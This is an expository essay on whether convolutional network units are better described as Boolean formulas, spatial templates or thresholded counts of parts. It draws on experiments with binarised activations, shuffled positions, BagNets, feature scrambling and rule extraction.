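Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the strength of a response is largely unimportant. This conclusion fits fc-7, which lost 0.4 points, better than conv-5, which lost 4.8. Still, a Boolean summary of these units loses fairly little for classification.

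The units themselves may still compute in a graded way. AlexNet's circle unit, in conv-4, responds more or less strongly to a single arc depending on the arc's size and rotation. A classifier given only whether such units are on can keep most of its accuracy without that detail.

The result doesn't show that a short formula would do as well, because the classifier adds up 9,216 on/off values (256 conv-5 units at 6 × 6 positions), each with its own weight. These values may also indirectly preserve some information about strength, since a strong response probably spreads over more positions than a weak one.

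The cut-off can also affect the loss. About 28% of the conv-5 responses are above zero, but Mu and Andreas's formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's responses. A cut-off that high would turn most of this experiment's 1s into 0s, and the loss could be much larger.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained a new classifier for each altered version, so their scores measure how much information about the objects remains, not how the intact network uses it. The layers before the altered one still computed with graded responses.

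### Shuffling and pooling positions

Pooling makes each unit indicate whether its feature appears anywhere in the photograph, which is an OR over positions. This reduced accuracy by 3.1 points in conv-5, and from 43.2% to 41.5% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Pooling raised the score in conv-3 and conv-4. Pooling can't add information, so the gain probably comes from the classifier having far fewer inputs to fit with about 5,000 training photographs. Small differences in these scores are therefore a poor guide to how much information a layer contains.

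Position mattered far more when the task was to draw a box around each object. Pooling conv-5 reduced the detection score from 47.6 to 25.4, while using on/off values reduced it only to 45.7. A box that cuts a car in half contains many of the same features as a box that fits it, and only the positions of those features show which box is better.

A network may use positions even though another network could manage without them. Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, separated the two questions by shuffling the inputs to the last 30% of the convolutional layers in VGG-16. They shuffled each unit's grid independently, which also separates features that were at the same position. The network classified small photographs from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes:

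| Shuffled in training | Shuffled in testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 74.10% |
| no | yes | 23.49% |
| yes | yes | 74.07% |
| yes | no | 73.74% |

The ordinary network depends heavily on positions in these layers, since shuffling them only during testing lowered its accuracy by 51 points. But a network trained with the shuffling reached almost the same accuracy as the ordinary network without it, so the task doesn't require position information in these layers. Shuffling responses among units instead of positions reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 1.04%, the level of random guessing.

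In the dog-head circuit, Olah and colleagues were surprised to find two separate pathways rather than a jumble of parts. The VGG-16 results suggest that a network may lose little accuracy when parts are jumbled in its late layers, and that it can learn a careful arrangement even when it doesn't strictly need one.

But the photographs were only 32 pixels wide, so late layers had few positions to shuffle. Fan and colleagues had to alter ResNet-50 to keep a final grid of 4 × 4 positions. On full-sized ImageNet photographs, they report results for shuffling in a much smaller share of the layers. VGG-16's accuracy was 73.51% with shuffling in the last 8% of its layers and 72.96% without it. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.47% to 74.68% with shuffling in the last 6%.

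Shuffling harmed early layers more than late ones. *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation* (Tang, Chin and colleagues, 2022) found a similar difference in four networks, where early stages were more sensitive to the layout of the objects in a scene and later stages to which objects they were. InceptionV1's car unit is in mixed4c, the fifth of nine modules, so neither result settles how much layout affects it.

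### Classifiers that see only small patches

A network can also learn from the start without information about how distant parts fit together. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built such networks by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3x3 convolutions with 1x1 convolutions, so that each unit in the last convolutional layer receives input from only a small square patch of pixels. The network, called a BagNet, scores every patch for every class and averages the scores over the photograph.

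With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the network's top five classes included the correct one for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, which were 224 pixels wide. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's.

When a window and a wheel are more than a patch apart, a BagNet can only add the evidence for each, not require one AND the other. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle would. Such a network can therefore seem to require several parts when it only needs enough total evidence.

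A BagNet is still a deep network within each patch, so it can learn how parts are arranged there. For example, a detector for a small wheel might respond only when the spokes are inside the rim. BagNets can also use evidence that isn't part of the object. They identified the tench, a large fish, partly by the fingers of the person holding it.

The accuracy of BagNets shows that ImageNet seldom requires combinations of distant parts, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks ignore them. Brendel and Bethge therefore tested ordinary networks too. They generated versions of photographs that keep the statistics of VGG-16's features but not the features' positions. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on these pictures, although people find many of them hard to recognise. The generation method doesn't work for ResNets, so this result can't be extended to them.

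Their other test comes closer to measuring the interaction term. They divided each photograph into square patches and replaced a quarter of them, spaced evenly, with their average colour. If the parts' contributions to the class score add, covering all these patches at once should change the score by the sum of the changes from covering each alone.

In VGG-16 the two quantities agreed well when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, so distant parts interacted little. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction. The measure of agreement was correlation, so a combined effect that was always half of what addition predicts would still count as perfect agreement.

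### When networks learn how parts fit together

Some classes depend on arrangement much more than others. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) measured this by scrambling features inside a network. Scrambling the image instead would cut through parts and create false edges where the pieces meet.

They first trained a base network whose last units each respond to a small square of the image, from 11 to 227 pixels wide. They then froze its weights and trained a follow-up network on its responses. Only the follow-up network could combine features from the whole image, so only it could use their long-range arrangement. They did this for 125 classes of line drawings, 50 classes of animal photographs, and ImageNet.

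Adding the follow-up network improved accuracy a lot on drawings when the base network saw only small squares. The gains on the two sets of photographs were small. Two controls tested whether arrangement was responsible:

- A follow-up network made only of 1x1 convolutions, which can't combine positions, gave only a slight gain.
- A follow-up network trained on features in one fixed, scrambled order gave a smaller gain on drawings and none on photographs.

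Farahat and colleagues also scrambled the features only during testing, using follow-up networks trained on the normal order. Accuracy fell sharply on drawings, less on ImageNet and only a little on animals. Moving features only to neighbouring positions reduced accuracy much less, so the loss came mainly from disrupting the overall arrangement rather than from moving the features at all.

ImageNet's overall result was intermediate, but scrambling affected some classes far more than others. In the 2022 preprint of the study, Farahat and colleagues divided each class's F1 score after scrambling by its score before, using the base network with 11-pixel squares. F1 combines the share of a class's images that the network labels correctly with the share of its answers for that class that are right. The ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 for ImageNet classes and from 0.61 to 0.96 for animals. Zebra,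 brain coral and rapeseed were among the least affected classes, while water tower, horse cart and electric locomotive were among the most affected.

So an AND over parts in fixed places describes a vehicle more plausibly than a zebra, whose stripes identify it in any order. But the strong effect on vehicles appeared only when the base network received small squares. Even for drawings, enlarging the squares beyond 47 pixels (about 4% of the image's area) helped little. Farahat and colleagues conclude that their networks learn how the pieces of a part fit together, but they found no evidence that the networks learn the shape of the whole object.

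Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found evidence that small-scale arrangement matters. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, they cut photographs into tiles and shuffled them. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy with a 3 × 3 grid of tiles, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid. Twenty people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second kept 76% of their accuracy with the 6 × 6 grid.

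Training made a large difference. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% on the 6 × 6 grid, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%, so the AlexNet and VGG-16 results may not hold for later networks. The photographs were also unusually easy, because Burgert and colleagues mostly chose ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence.

The fall to 28% is compatible with BagNets doing well on 33-pixel patches, because shuffling the tiles changes what is inside the patches as well as their order. A BagNet uses overlapping patches, and the tiles here are about 37 pixels wide. A 33-pixel patch fits completely inside a tile at only 5 × 5 = 25 of 1,369 possible positions, or under 2%, so almost every patch contains a false edge.

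In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this problem by using an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 tiles. For example, the tiles form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both pictures. There are nine kinds of object, so guessing would succeed for about 1% of pairs.

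| Network | Pairs with both pictures right |
|---|---|
| BagNets | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.67% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on class labels | 23.61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images with text | 77.78% |

The two ViT networks are transformers, which can combine distant parts of an image in every layer. Their ImageNet accuracy is nearly the same (76.35% and 74.96%), so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network uses the arrangement of parts. All the scores are consistent with a test of 72 pairs, in which case ResNet-50 got 12 right.

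A high score on this test is strong evidence that a network uses arrangement, because the tiles are the same in both pictures. A low score is harder to interpret, since a network also fails if it can't recognise the painted style, so Doshi and colleagues also compared the networks' internal responses. In every layer of ResNet-50, two pictures with the same tiles and different objects gave more similar responses than two pictures of the same object with different tiles. One would expect this if later units mostly add up parts.

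The training task can also affect how sensitive a network is to the arrangement of parts. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that two networks trained to recognise faces detected changes in a face's layout as well as in its features. All faces have eyes, a nose and a mouth, so a network can't distinguish people just by counting parts.

### A formula, a template and a count

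These experiments suggest three ways to describe a unit. A Boolean formula lists parts joined by AND, OR and NOT. A spatial template gives each part a weight at each position. A thresholded sum, in its simplest form, requires at least a certain number of parts, wherever they are.

Take a car with two windows above two wheels. In the template, each window adds 1 in the top half and subtracts 1 in the bottom half, and each wheel does the opposite. There is no bias before the ReLU. The descriptions then predict:

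| Description | Whole car | Wheels hidden | Rear half hidden | Wheels above windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| window AND wheel | yes | no | yes | yes |
| window OR wheel | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| at least three of four parts | yes | no | no | yes |
| spatial template | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The AND formula's output for a half-hidden car depends on which half is hidden. It rejects a car whose wheels are behind a hedge but accepts one whose rear half is behind a lorry, because a window and a wheel are still visible. The count and the template both treat the two cases alike, but the template predicts a weaker response instead of none.

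Only the template rejects the scrambled car. A formula that specified positions, such as "window in the top half AND wheel in the bottom half", could also reject it, but it would then reject the car behind the hedge too.

A real unit adds a bias to its template's prediction before the ReLU. With a bias of −2.5, the predictions become 1.5, 0, 0 and 0, so the unit fires only when more than half of the car is present. The template with its bias is closer to the unit's actual arithmetic than a formula, which leaves out the strengths and usually the positions, or a count, which leaves out the differences between weights.

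The masking test in VGG-16 supports treating the class score of a half-hidden car as a graded sum. If distant parts interact little, hiding some of them should remove only their own contributions from the score. Farahat and colleagues also searched for the smallest crop of each image that a network still classified correctly. Networks whose units responded to large squares often needed only a small crop, such as a zebra's face, while networks limited to small squares needed more of the image. Learning how the pieces of a part fit together can therefore make a network less dependent on seeing the whole object.

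The prediction for the scrambled car depends on the size of the pieces. If the car fills the photograph, a 3 × 3 grid leaves many windows and wheels largely intact, and ResNet-50's small loss of accuracy on such grids is consistent with a count of parts. A 6 × 6 grid cuts through the parts, and something like a template then describes the network better. These descriptions apply to the network's output, not to each of its units. InceptionV1's car unit could stop responding to a scrambled car while other units kept the class score high.

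The descriptions also differ in length. "Window AND wheel" has two terms. The published template for the car unit has 75 weights, or 12,800 if it includes every unit in the previous layer. A counting rule takes only a list of parts and one number to state, but it becomes long when written with AND and OR. The unit from the first section that requires any seven of ten inputs would take 120 ANDs of seven inputs each, joined by OR, for a total of 840 terms.

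Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured this trade-off between length and accuracy. They used cut-offs to label the unit and each of its inputs as on or off. They ranked the inputs by the size of their weights and tested every rule of the form "at least M of the first N", where an input with a negative weight counts towards M when it is off. They chose among these rules using a penalty on each rule's length when written with AND and OR.

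Their worked example is a unit in the first layer of a network that classifies small pictures of clothes. Its inputs are the pixels of a 5 × 5 patch, so a rule for it keeps their positions. It amounts to a template with every weight rounded to +1, 0 or −1. (Binarised networks similarly restrict weights and responses to +1 and −1, but do so during training.) As the penalty increased, the search returned three rules:

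| Rule | Terms when written with AND and OR | Error relative to the longest rule |
|---|---|---|
| at least 5 of 13 | 6,435 | 1 |
| at least 3 of 4 | 12 | 1.7 |
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 5.2 |

The paper prints the errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%. These are probably fractions with a percent sign added by mistake, meaning 2.5%, 4.3% and 13%, because the paper also gives an error of 0.013%, rather than 1.3%, for a final layer it lists as 98.7% accurate.

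In this example, cutting the number of terms from 6,435 to 12 less than doubles the error. This wasn't typical of hidden layers, where Odense and d'Avila Garcez often found no rule that was both short and accurate. In the final layer of three small networks, which classified digits, clothes and faces, short rules agreed with the network at least 98.7% of the time. ReLU units in the first two layers needed longer rules than units whose activation function levels off at high values, perhaps because strong inputs to a ReLU keep increasing its response.

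Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that hidden layers are hard to describe with short rules because many inputs matter too little individually to include in a rule but have a large effect together. Agrawal and colleagues found something similar in AlexNet when they ranked the 256 units of conv-5 by how useful they were for recognising cars. The best three units were enough for half of the full performance, but reaching 90% took 30.
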